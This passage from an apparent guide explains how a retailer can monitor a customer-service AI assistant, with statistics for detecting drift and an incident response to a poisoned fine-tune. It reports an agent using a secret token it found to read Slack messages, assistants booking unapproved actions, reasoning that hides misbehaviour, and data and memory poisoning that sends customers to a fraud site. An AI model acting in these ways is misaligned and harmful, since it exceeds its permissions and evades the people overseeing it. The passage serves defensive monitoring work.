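| Service | Replies that fail or take over 10 seconds | Server logs | They exceed 2% in an hour | Continuously | Engineer on call |
| Service | Conversations kept past their deletion date | Storage records | There is one | Weekly | Privacy officer |
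| Safety | Dangerous advice on gas, fire or electricity | Every conversation on these subjects | Staff confirm one case | Daily | Head of product safety |
| Safety | Distressed customers who get no offer of human help | Whole conversations that a classifier flags | Staff confirm one case | Within the hour | Customer-service shift manager |
| Safety | Injury or damage after following advice | Repair engineers' visit reports | There is one report | Daily | Head of product safety |
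| Security | Actions outside permission | Log of every action the assistant attempts | One succeeds, or the software blocks ten in a day | Continuously | Head of security |
| Security | Unusual access | Account and order-system logs | One account requests more than 20 different orders in an hour | Continuously | Head of security |
| Security | Attempts at misuse | Input-filter records | The daily count is double last month's average | Daily | Head of security |
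| Ethics | Unequal error rates | 300 checked conversations per group | Two groups differ by more than 2 percentage points | Monthly | Head of data |
| Ethics | Manipulative selling | Random conversations, orders and cancellations | Staff confirm it in more than 0.5% | Monthly | Head of compliance |
| Ethics | Overreliance | A study with 100 volunteers | More than 20 accept a harmless error unchecked | Twice a year | Head of customer research |
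| Ethics | Private details in summaries or shared notes | 200 random entries | There is one | Monthly | Privacy officer |

In a small company one person may hold several of these jobs, but the head of sales shouldn't decide whether the assistant's selling is manipulative. Small differences in the percentages can be due to chance, so they need a statistical test before anyone concludes that the assistant has changed.

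### Safety: harmful advice and distress

Staff can read every conversation about gas, fire and electricity if there are few of them. At two minutes each, 150 a week would take five hours. Finding them all is harder. A customer who writes that her cooker smells of rotten eggs may be describing a gas leak, but a search for keywords such as "gas" would miss her message.

Distress is also hard to recognize from one message. OpenAI says that in its difficult tests of self-harm and violence, typically no single message reveals the danger, but it can become clear from the whole conversation. A customer might ask for a refund, mention that she has lost her job, and later write that she can't see a way out. The software should therefore give the classifier the conversation so far, not just the latest message. The classifier will still raise false alarms, for example when a customer writes that her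 dishwasher is "dying".

A weekly report is too late for someone in danger, so a flag should go straight to a person who can take over the chat. Shop staff are not counsellors, so they need written instructions on when to call the emergency services and what to say in the meantime.

### Security: misuse, unusual access and actions outside permission

Security monitoring should cover the assistant's actions as well as users' requests. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks showed how an ordinary request can lead to an action that nobody approved. In one case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a service's secret access token and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. A monitoring model flagged 34 of the tasks (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Astra's predecessor.

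The order system can enforce limits such as the ban on changing delivery addresses, and it should record every attempt it blocks. A permitted action that the customer didn't want is harder to detect. Suppose she asks what returning a toaster would cost, and the assistant books the return. A second model can compare her request with the action, but having the assistant ask her to confirm before it acts costs less.

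Telling a model when to seek confirmation can greatly reduce unauthorized transactions, but monitoring is still necessary. In workplace tests that OpenAI designed to provoke mistakes, such a rule cut the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Real customers would try to provoke mistakes less often, so these figures don't predict the rate in a shop.

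OpenAI says action logs are usually enough to detect destructive acts, but subtler misbehaviour can look like an honest mistake. A model's written reasoning sometimes helps to distinguish the two, but it is becoming weaker evidence because Astra's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour less often than earlier models' did.

To detect unusual access, the retailer compares each account's activity with that of normal customers. Almost nobody needs access to 20 different orders in an hour, but a small business that buys kettles for holiday flats might, so staff should check before blocking an account.

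### Ethics: unequal errors, manipulation, overreliance and privacy

An average can hide poor service to one group. If the assistant gives wrong answers to 3% of English messages and 6% of French ones, and a fifth of the messages are French, the overall error rate is 3.6%. That seems close enough to the English rate that nobody would investigate.

The retailer can easily detect a customer's language, but it doesn't know most customers' age, ethnicity or disabilities, and collecting these details just to check for fairness would intrude on their privacy. It can instead send the assistant pairs of questions that differ only in the customer's name. It can also ask volunteers to describe themselves and rate their conversations. A blind volunteer would quickly notice if a screen reader garbled the assistant's tables, a problem that paired questions wouldn't reveal.

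To look for manipulation, staff need to define how it differs from ordinary selling. Recommending a limescale filter to someone in a hard-water area is useful, but it is manipulative to claim without evidence that a customer's noisy fridge may fail tonight and then offer her a warranty. Staff can check a random sample of conversations for false urgency and unrequested offers, then see whether those customers cancelled their purchases more often than others.

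Overreliance is hard to detect in logs because users who trust a wrong answer often leave satisfied. In the Anthropic pilot, a Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. They usually directed the work and adapted the result, but some understood it better than others. Claude itself classified the conversations, so the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern.

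The retailer could measure overreliance by asking 100 volunteers to choose a replacement vacuum-cleaner bag, having the assistant name one that doesn't fit, and counting how many check the linked manual. The researchers would correct the mistake before anyone bought the bag.

### The instruments and their error rates

Automated classifiers can check every conversation, but they have the same limits as when they screen training data. The best memory-attack detector that Dash and colleagues tried missed more than half of the attacks that resembled ordinary facts.

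A language model can also judge live replies, for example by checking them for false urgency. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues prefer a judge from a different model family than the model under test, and compare its verdicts with those of human experts. A judge's accuracy on one task is weak evidence of its accuracy on another, so the retailer has to measure accuracy on its own conversations.

Suppose the judge flags 3% of conversations as containing bad advice. Staff check a separate labelled set and find that it catches 80% of bad conversations (r) and wrongly flags 2% of good ones (f). If m is the share that it flags in real use, the true share of bad conversations is

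p = (m − f) / (r − f)

Here p is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. Of 300 flagged conversations, only about 103 are bad. The estimate is also sensitive to f. If f is really 2.5%, p drops to 0.65%, so the labelled set has to include plenty of good conversations as well as bad ones to estimate f accurately.

Human reviewers can recognize new problems, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. Having two people separately label the same 100 conversations shows how often they disagree. Reviewers should also read a random sample of conversations that no program flagged, to find problems the programs miss.

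User reports cost little to collect, but the people who send them don't represent all users. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Users also can't report errors they don't notice, and a customer who was told the wrong refund period may never find out.

In field studies, researchers observe people using the product and follow what happens afterwards. These studies are the best way to learn whether a repair worked, but they take time. Another participant said approval alone can take months, even for studies exempt from the usual ethics rules. By then the retailer may be running a different model.

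### Summaries that hide the conversations

A builder can study usage without having staff read individual chats. Anthropic introduced a tool for this in 2024 under the name Clio and now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads a sample of conversations and answers a question about each, such as what the user wanted, leaving out personal details.
2. A program groups similar answers.
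3. It drops groups with too few conversations or accounts.
4. Another model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
5. A further model checks the descriptions for private information.

*Clio* (2024) reports that the tool reconstructed topics with 94% accuracy in a test where the topics were known. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their group's description. Both figures are for topics, and Anthropic didn't validate the tool in that work for judging a model's behaviour or a user's emotions.

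The descriptions also tend to exaggerate problems. Agreement with a user can be labeled "uncritical sycophancy", and asking for a fault in every conversation will produce one even when nothing went wrong. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so Anthropic warns against using the groups to estimate how common a harm is.

Such a tool would help the retailer notice that customers have started asking about gas hobs, and a classifier could then count those conversations. It would be poor at finding rare faults, such as five dangerous answers. To protect individual customers, the program requires at least 50 conversations per group, so it would drop those five or merge them into a broader group.

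How well Clio protects users' privacy is disputed. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks with summaries from the 2026 pilot, and the researchers couldn't identify any user. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical histories from up to 65% of invented medical chats processed by a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical, partly because outsiders don't know in advance which period a study will sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers would know the study's design, and argue only formal mathematical guarantees of privacy are enough.

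Neither result establishes how large the risk is for a live service, because the audit covered one release and the attack used synthetic targets. Sampling protects a retailer less than it protects Anthropic, because the retailer's sample may include most of its conversations. The retailer should keep the summaries inside the company and limit who can read them.

### Objections to monitoring

Privacy is the most serious objection to monitoring. Customers who ask about a broken washing machine may mention an illness or a divorce, and few expect an employee to read it. The retailer should tell them about the monitoring, remove names before review, record which employee opened which conversation, and delete the text after a fixed period. These measures reduce the intrusion, but someone still has to read the conversations about gas, and preventing an explosion is a strong enough reason to do so.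 The retailer shouldn't read conversations just to check whether customers like the assistant's jokes, because an anonymous survey would be enough.

The retailer's monitoring staff are likely to cost more than the computing. If a judge model cost one cent per conversation, checking all 10,000 would cost $100 a week, while a person reading 400 of them at two minutes each would need over 13 hours. Computing is a larger share of the cost for a developer that monitors long tasks by coding agents, and OpenAI describes the compute cost of monitoring all of Astra's tool use as significant. The retailer can save money by reading fewer ordinary refund conversations, but not by skipping the dangerous subjects.

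A third complaint is that companies measure what is easy. Workshop participants raised the streetlight effect, which means searching only where data is already available, and Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Satisfaction scores are one example. Early results from an Oxford group in Anthropic's pilot link refusals and disagreement by Claude to pushback from users, so an assistant may score higher partly by giving in. If a manager's bonus depended on having few distress flags, the quickest way to earn it would be to make the classifier less sensitive. The retailer can reduce this risk by using evidence that the assistant's team doesn't control, such as repair engineers' reports.

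That still leaves the builder judging itself. Outside review helps, though reviewers may be only partly independent. The groups in Anthropic's pilot chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings, but Anthropic picked groups it already knew, made the final decision on which data to share, and reviewed the write-ups for accuracy. The retailer could let an outside auditor draw a random sample each year, with personal details removed, and report to the board instead of the team that runs the assistant.

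### What the builder and its supplier can see

If a supplier runs the model, the retailer can record customers' messages, the retrieved documents, the replies and every action its own software carries out. It can't examine the model's activations and may not receive the full reasoning. It won't know what the supplier's monitors have flagged unless the supplier tells it.

The supplier receives all the text that the retailer sends, including any names and addresses, and can monitor it directly. OpenAI's system covers all tool-using requests in Astra's external release. But the supplier can't see whether the customer got her refund, or whether the repair flooded her kitchen. According to some papers reviewed by Rao and colleagues, developers often don't know how people use their models unless the companies deploying them share what they learn, and privacy law and contracts can prevent that sharing.

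A supplier's privacy statement may cover less than it appears to. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations, but that promise covers only Clio. Anthropic's privacy analysis for the 2026 pilot doesn't cover the company's general handling of user data, and the pilot included no data from business customers who use the API.

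The contract should state who at the supplier can read requests, for what reasons, and how long the supplier keeps them. It should also require the supplier to tell the retailer about serious flags on the retailer's traffic. The retailer can limit what the supplier learns by replacing each customer's name with a random code before sending the request, and keeping the list that links codes to names on its own machines.

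## Telling a real change in behaviour from noise

Under its monitoring plan, the retailer acts if more than 1% of a weekly sample of 500 refund answers contradict the policy, so six wrong answers raise an alarm. But if the assistant's true error rate were a steady 0.6%, about 8% of weekly samples would contain six or more errors by chance, causing roughly four false alarms a year. If the true rate had risen to 1.5%, about a quarter of samples would still contain five or fewer errors and raise no alarm. To interpret an alarm, the retailer needs to know how much the weekly error count varies when the true error rate has not changed.

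It can find out with this procedure:

1. Record a baseline. Run a regression set, which is a fixed set of test requests, and save every reply with the model version, instructions, settings and a copy of the document store.
2. Run the set again on the unchanged system to measure the noise.
3. Run the set on every new version, and compare the results with the last approved version and the oldest baseline.
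4. Watch a random sample of live traffic for problems that the set doesn't cover.
5. When an alarm sounds, find out which part of the product changed before guessing why.

### Measuring the noise

A model's software usually picks each token partly at random, so two replies to the same request can differ. Turning that randomness off doesn't make a hosted model fully repeatable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens kept fluctuating. A supplier processes many customers' requests together, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the arithmetic, as can the choice of machine.

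Test scores can vary even when a model has not been modified. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that one unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. Kaplan also cites a comparison of 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the same version gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

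The retailer must also score both runs in the same way. If a language model marks the replies, its mistakes largely cancel out when the same version marks both runs. If the supplier updates that model between runs, the assistant may appear to have changed when only the marking has. Staff can then re-mark the saved baseline replies with the new version, which is one reason to keep full replies and not just scores.

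### Comparing two versions request by request

Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure of how much a new version changes what the product does:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome it gets from version t, such as an answer, a refusal, a handover to staff or a booked return. D is the share of requests whose outcome type changes between versions. The builder estimates D on the regression set.

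Suppose the retailer's set has 2,000 requests. When staff run the old version twice, 60 outcomes, or 3%, differ between the runs. When they switch to the new version, 90 outcomes, or 4.5%, change. About 60 changes would probably have happened anyway, so the extra 30 are the evidence of a real difference. Staff can't tell from the count which 30 those are, so they should read all 90 and rerun the doubtful ones several times.

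D can reveal changes that an average hides. If 50 requests that used to get an answer now go to staff, and 50 that used to go to staff now get an answer, the share of handovers stays the same but D is 5%. A high D doesn't mean that the new version is worse, since an update may hand dangerous questions to staff for the first time.

D does not detect a change in an answer's content if the outcome type stays the same. If the old version gives the refund period as 30 days and the new one gives it as 90, both count as "answer", so Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness as well. D also weights every request equally, so one newly dangerous answer about a gas hob adds only 0.05 percentage points. Because D covers only the requests in the set, Abbas and colleagues advise also testing each update on new requests that reflect how use has shifted.

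### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the assistant answers 3,000 independent test requests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. With 10,000 conversations a week, a rate just under the limit could still mean nearly ten failures a week. Asking 100 questions 30 times each would not count as 3,000 independent trials.

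Comparing two low failure rates takes far more data. The number of trials needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which wrongly reports a difference in 5% of comparisons between identical versions. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To tell 1.0% from 1.5%, the retailer needs about 7,700 trials per version. If staff spent two minutes marking each reply, they would need over 500 hours.

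By the same formula, comparing 500 refund conversations from one week with 500 from another can reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the new rate is at least about 3.7%. The weekly sample is good for catching a serious fault, but it can't rule out a small one.

Asking both versions the same questions can reduce the work, because the retailer then compares each question with itself. If only 1% of questions switch between right and wrong, about 3,100 pairs are enough to detect a half-point rise. Rewording questions to get more trials is less efficient. In Kaplan's data, replies to six paraphrases of one question were so similar that they increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold. In the worst case, the retailer would need about 23,000 such replies per version instead of 7,700.

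### Checking results every day

Suppose a program runs 20 independent checks every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if nothing changes, it raises an average of one false alarm a day, and at least one on 64% of days. Staff would soon learn to ignore it. Lowering each check's false-alarm rate to 0.25% cuts the average to one every 20 days. But the comparison of 1.0% with 1.5% would then need about 14,700 trials per version to keep 80% power.

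Testing results repeatedly as they accumulate causes a similar problem. If staff run an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends methods that stay valid however often staff check the results.

One such method works like a fair bet. Suppose the assistant's normal error rate is 1%, and the retailer wants to know if it doubles. A program starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each conversation that staff check. A wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.02/0.01, which is 2, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. While the true error rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

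0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Staff can check it every hour without raising that risk. Statisticians call a score of this kind an e-process.

However, the e-process reacts slowly after a long period with few errors. After six months at a 1% error rate, with 500 checked conversations a week, the score will typically have shrunk almost to zero. If the error rate then doubles, the score will take about five months to reach 20.

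Change-point detection deals with this by looking for the moment when a series of results starts to follow a different pattern. Xie traces the field back to work by Page in 1954. Page's method, known as CUSUM, uses the logarithm of the same multipliers but never lets the total fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log[f₁(zₜ)/f₀(zₜ)])

zₜ is the latest result, f₀ gives its probability under normal behaviour, and f₁ gives its probability after the change. The program raises an alarm when Wₜ exceeds a limit b. In the refund example, each wrong answer adds 0.69 and each right one subtracts about 0.01.

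The retailer sets b by deciding how many false alarms it can tolerate. With b at about 10.2, false alarms come at least 26,000 conversations apart on average, or a year's worth. A doubling of the error rate then takes about five weeks to detect, while a jump to 5% takes less than a week. With a lower b, the retailer would detect both sooner but get more false alarms.

The calculation assumes that each conversation is independent evidence. After a product recall, 40 customers might ask the same question in a day, and one mistake in the policy would count 40 times. Xie stresses this kind of dependence, which arises whenever users react to earlier answers or the product draws on a shared source. The retailer could count near-identical questions once per day when it looks for a general decline. It could raise a separate alarm for the repeated mistake.

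### Detecting a supplier's unannounced change

A retailer that calls a model over an API may not hear about every change its supplier makes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gives examples of such changes, including fine-tuning the model, storing its weights less precisely, replacing it with a smaller model trained to imitate it, and rewriting its standing instructions. A program can look for these changes with short, cheap requests unrelated to refunds.

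Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a tool called Stability Monitor that takes a "fingerprint" of a hosted model every few hours. Each fingerprint consists of 800 brief requests from a fixed set of prompts. The tool converts the replies into embeddings and compares them with the baseline using the energy distance:

2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

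X and X′ are replies from the baseline, Y and Y′ are new replies to the same prompt, and E means the average. The result is near zero if old replies differ from new ones no more than replies within each group differ from each other. To see whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tool mixes the old and new replies, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large. It combines the evidence from successive fingerprints in an e-process, and after an alarm it adopts the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

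Leshin and colleagues tested the tool by changing a model on their own server. The tool detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and less precise weights at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a slight reduction in the randomness of the replies. They made each change after only a few fingerprints, so the test doesn't show how quickly the tool would detect a change after months of stability.

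On live services, the same model behaved quite differently from one host to another. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of Kimi-K2 at one host triggered an alarm, while the version hosted by the model's developer never did. A builder can infer from constant alarms that a service is unstable, but can't use them to find the day something important changed.

Chauvin and colleagues use less data by sending a one-letter prompt, asking for one token, and comparing the average log probabilities of the most likely tokens at two times. On deliberately altered copies of five small models, their method reached an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeating 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking every hour for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $332. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, return log probabilities. Light fine-tuning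 that adds a small adapter was hard to detect with any of the methods.

They also checked 189 real services hourly for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across the 14 services hosted by Fireworks, or 2.2 per service per year. Neither tool shows whether a change matters to customers, so the retailer should run its full regression set after an alarm.

### Measuring drift in a model's disposition

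Kaplan's October 2026 study calibrates a test of a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests or accepting human control. Kaplan tests an unchanged model twice, then tests models with known amounts of harmful training, much as a technician checks a laboratory scale by weighing the same object twice and then trying known weights.

The test had three groups of prompts. The first had 30 questions about whether the model would take more resources or power than its task needed, and the second had 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question came in six wordings. The third group had 35 harmful requests. Another language model classified the replies.

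Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. The main baseline was a copy fine-tuned only on correct answers, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

An unchanged model's score on the power-seeking questions typically changed by about 3 percentage points when it was retested. The difference looked statistically significant in 2 of 40 retests, the number expected by chance at the 5% significance level. When the classifier marked 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. Most of the noise came from the tested models, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier would.

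The smallest change a test can reliably detect, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, is 2.8 standard errors. For most comparisons on the power-seeking and human-control questions, that was between about 3 and 11 percentage points. For the harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, which is too coarse for a release decision. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions.

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and this setting had a dramatic effect. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers to the power-seeking questions, in percentage points:

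| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama, which has no reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75%, a tester who left reasoning on would have found nothing wrong. With reasoning off, the same weights gave far worse answers, and readings of the model's activations had also moved most of the way towards those of the fully harmful version. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide roughly four-fifths of the drift. The reasoning looked as acceptable as the answers that followed it, so the model doesn't seem to have been planning something harmful and then covering it up.

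Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler seemed to hide some of the drift too, though that result is less certain. It makes sense for the retailer to test with reasoning on and off, since an engineer who later switches it off to save money could otherwise release untested behaviour.

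An overall average can also miss drift. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the fully harmful version scored only 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise, but about 18 points lower on the power-seeking questions.

The study used two small models and drift that Kaplan created on purpose, and it did not test suppliers' updates. Kaplan tested most shares of harmful training data with only one training run. The questions looked like tests, so a model that deliberately behaves well when tested could pass. The method is more widely useful than the exact figures, and builders can repeat it with their own questions.

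### Raising alarms in live traffic

A regression set shows whether a version has changed, but live monitoring also has to identify the conversations that need attention now. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simple method in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A second model gives a safety score after each step or message, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below a threshold λ.

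The builder sets λ using past conversations that people have labelled safe. It chooses the highest threshold for which

[n/(n + 1)] × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe conversations, R(λ) is the share that the threshold would wrongly flag, and ε is the false-alarm rate the builder will accept. With 999 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most 49 of them. A stricter version allows for the possibility that the labelled sample was unusually easy.

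Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with two e-process monitors, which learn how scores normally develop over a conversation. The tests used mathematical solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, and two sets of harmful exchanges. The single threshold performed about as well overall and raised alarms earlier. On the mathematics problems, it flagged bad solutions about halfway through, on average. The e-process monitors caught more of them, but much later. One of the e-process monitors also exceeded its false-alarm limit at the two strictest settings on Mistral-7B.

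The quality of the safety score mattered more than the statistical method. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful replies when they used a scoring model trained on the same kind of data, but fewer than 80% when they used a general safety filter on older conversations with human attackers. Using the model's own token probabilities as the score took almost no extra computation, but at a false-alarm rate near 30% it caught about half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% for a dedicated scoring model.

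A 5% limit would allow up to about 500 false alarms among the retailer's 10,000 weekly conversations, so the retailer would need a stricter limit or a quick second check. The guarantee also holds only while live conversations resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If customers start asking about gas hobs, the retailer has to label new examples and reset the threshold. The method checks one conversation at a time and doesn't detect drift by itself, but the retailer can track weekly alarms with CUSUM.

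Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, look for drift across whole batches of text. Their system compares a new batch of online comments with an older one and retrains a toxicity classifier if any of seven measures rises too far. They tested it on later comments from the dataset that had trained the classifier, Civil Comments, and then on DynaHate, a set of hate speech written to fool classifiers. These are five of the seven measures, with those that triggered in bold:

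| What changed | Threshold | Later Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall wording | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Share of comments attacking an identity group | 0.005 | **0.033** | No labels |
| Classifier's uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.007 | **0.219** |
| Average predicted toxicity | 0.03 | −0.001 | **0.141** |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | 0.005 | **0.012** | **0.131** |

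The wording measure did not trigger in either test, although the classifier was missing more toxic comments in both. This result supports monitoring dangerous subjects separately. But Xin and colleagues chose the thresholds by judgement, and a wording threshold of 0.25 would have flagged DynaHate. They also leave calibration to future work, so nobody knows how often two ordinary batches would trigger one of the seven measures.

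Retraining on 800 comments chosen for their difficulty raised the share of toxic comments caught from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Retraining on a random sample with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments gave 85.0% and 81.7%. However, the random sample's results on Civil Comments are inconsistent. If 85.0% were caught, missed toxic comments should make up about 7.5% of the total, but the paper gives 5.0%. The advantage of choosing difficult comments is therefore uncertain.

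The study used a small classifier and labelled data, whereas a support assistant's mistakes may take weeks to discover. Automatically retraining on whatever data set off an alarm would also expose the model to the kind of poisoning that Huang and colleagues demonstrated on safety filters.

### Is it drift or an attack?

NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. This assumes that attackers often want a large effect quickly. But drift can also be abrupt. One of the guidance's examples of drift is a merger that changes who needs access to which records, and that change could happen overnight.

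A supplier's update can be just as abrupt. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. But an attack can change a model's behaviour gradually, as when false ratings arrive a few at a time, or have no visible effect until a backdoor is triggered.

The speed of a change is still useful because an abrupt one has a date. Staff can look up what else happened that day, such as a release, a document upload or a supplier's notice. A better diagnosis then changes one part of the product at a time:

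| What staff compare | What they keep the same | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline scores and today's scores for the same saved replies | The replies | The judge or the marking rules |
| The old and current versions | Requests, document store and an empty memory | The model, instructions, filters or settings |
| Last month's requests and this week's | Version, store and memory | What customers ask |
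| The saved and current stores, then memory on and off | Version and requests | A document or a note |

Suppose errors in live refund conversations rise from 1% to 3% in two weeks. The judge gives the saved replies the same scores as before, and the old and current versions do equally well with the saved document store. When staff put this week's questions to the current version with last month's store, errors fall back to 1%. The cause is therefore in the document store, and staff check the upload log and find a manufacturer's leaflet with a 90-day return period.

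If the error rate rises because customers are asking different questions, the assistant may not have become worse at anything. If it gets 5% of repair questions wrong and 1% of all others, and repair questions grow from 2% to 12% of traffic, the overall error rate rises from 1.08% to 1.48%. Comparing error rates by subject would show that they haven't changed. The product still has a problem, because more customers are asking the questions it handles badly.

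Sometimes no single alteration explains a change in behaviour. Before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested each alteration alone, and each looked beneficial. If reversing one alteration at a time doesn't restore the old behaviour, staff should reverse them in pairs. If a retailer's supplier has retired the old model, the retailer can only compare new replies with those it saved from the old one.

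Comparing a model with a much older version makes slow poisoning easier to detect. Suppose false ratings raise the error rate by 0.3 percentage points every quarter, starting from 1.0%. Detecting the first quarter's rise would take about 19,800 trials per version. After a year the rate would be 2.2%, and detecting the rise since the original version would take only about 1,700 trials per version. A backdoor that stays inactive during the trials could pass every comparison in the table, so developers still need to search for triggers before release and keep records of who supplied the training data.

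Finding the part that changed doesn't show whether anyone meant harm. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which altered standing instructions reached users of Grok, xAI's assistant, on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. To judge intent, investigators need evidence about people, such as which account made the change, whether its owner had approval, and what else the account did. At the retailer, an honest manufacturer may have uploaded an outdated leaflet. But if the same account also uploaded false refund periods for three rival brands, a mistake is much less likely.

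## Responding to a harmful change, and what the law requires

Customers may be losing money while staff work out what changed, so the retailer has to decide in advance what to do first. Suppose that on Tuesday 31 March a customer phones to say that the assistant sent her to a website to collect a refund for a toaster. She entered her card number, and the site took £400. The retailer has never heard of the site. Version 7 of the assistant, which the retailer fine-tuned on the 50,000 conversations it approved on 2 March, has been live for eight days.

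### From the phone call to a restored version

Staff first find her conversation in the log and confirm that the assistant did write the address, so she isn't misremembering a phishing email. They then ask version 7 her question fifty times. If the fault appeared in only 4% of replies, fifty tries would have an 87% chance of producing it at least once, so failing to reproduce it wouldn't disprove her report. They also search every reply since the release and find the address in 41 conversations, all with customers who asked for a refund by bank transfer.

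Next, the engineer on call limits what the assistant can do. She sets the output filter to remove any link that isn't on a list of the retailer's own pages, and sends refund questions to staff. Parcel tracking keeps working. If 1,500 of the week's 10,000 conversations are about refunds and each takes a person six minutes, this adds about 21 hours of work a day. The engineer should be able to switch off the assistant's refund handling without asking anyone, since an unnecessary shutdown costs some wages. Switching it back on should need the head of security's approval, because restarting too early could cost more customers their savings.

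Before changing anything else, staff copy the weights, instructions, filter settings, document store, memory and conversations, and hash the copies. They also pause automatic deletion, which could otherwise remove the earliest cases. Investigators need the poisoned examples, so the retailer should keep them in separate, locked storage and erase them securely when the case closes. NSA's advice against storing suspicious data is about what a builder lets into its training database, so it does not rule this out.

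To find the cause, staff change one part at a time. They test version 7 with an empty memory and last month's document store. It gives the address in response to 46 of 50 requests that mention a bank transfer, and to none of 50 that don't. It still does so with version 6's instructions, but version 6 never does, so the fault is in version 7's weights. Staff search the training data and find the site in 60 conversations, all written by one of the contractor's workers. He wrote them before the retailer approved the file, so every hash still matches.

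Staff then find that the fault has spread. For 12 of the 41 customers, the assistant saved a note that the customer collects refunds at this site. When staff give version 6 those notes, it repeats the address too, so replacing only the model would have left these 12 people exposed. The 41 conversations are also in the pool for the next round of fine-tuning and could help teach version 8 the same answer. Staff delete the notes and anything derived from them, and take the conversations out of the pool.

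They can now roll back by restoring version 6 as a complete release, with its own chat template, instructions, filters and settings. They check that the worker contributed nothing to version 6's training data. They also rerun the questions about gas, fire and electricity, since version 7 may have corrected a dangerous answer that version 6 still gives. They keep the link filter on. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw its GPT-4o update, and a builder that has never practised a rollback doesn't know how long its own would take.

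Staff should phone the 41 customers on the first afternoon, before they know the cause, because a bank can sometimes stop a payment if it hears quickly. They should phone rather than email because an email about a refund fraud with a link in it would look like another fraud. The retailer should also promptly tell the card companies, the police, the company that hosts the site, and the contractor, whose other clients may have trained on the same worker's text. Those clients might not hear otherwise, because Rao and colleagues list a lack of information sharing about incidents as a general obstacle to monitoring.

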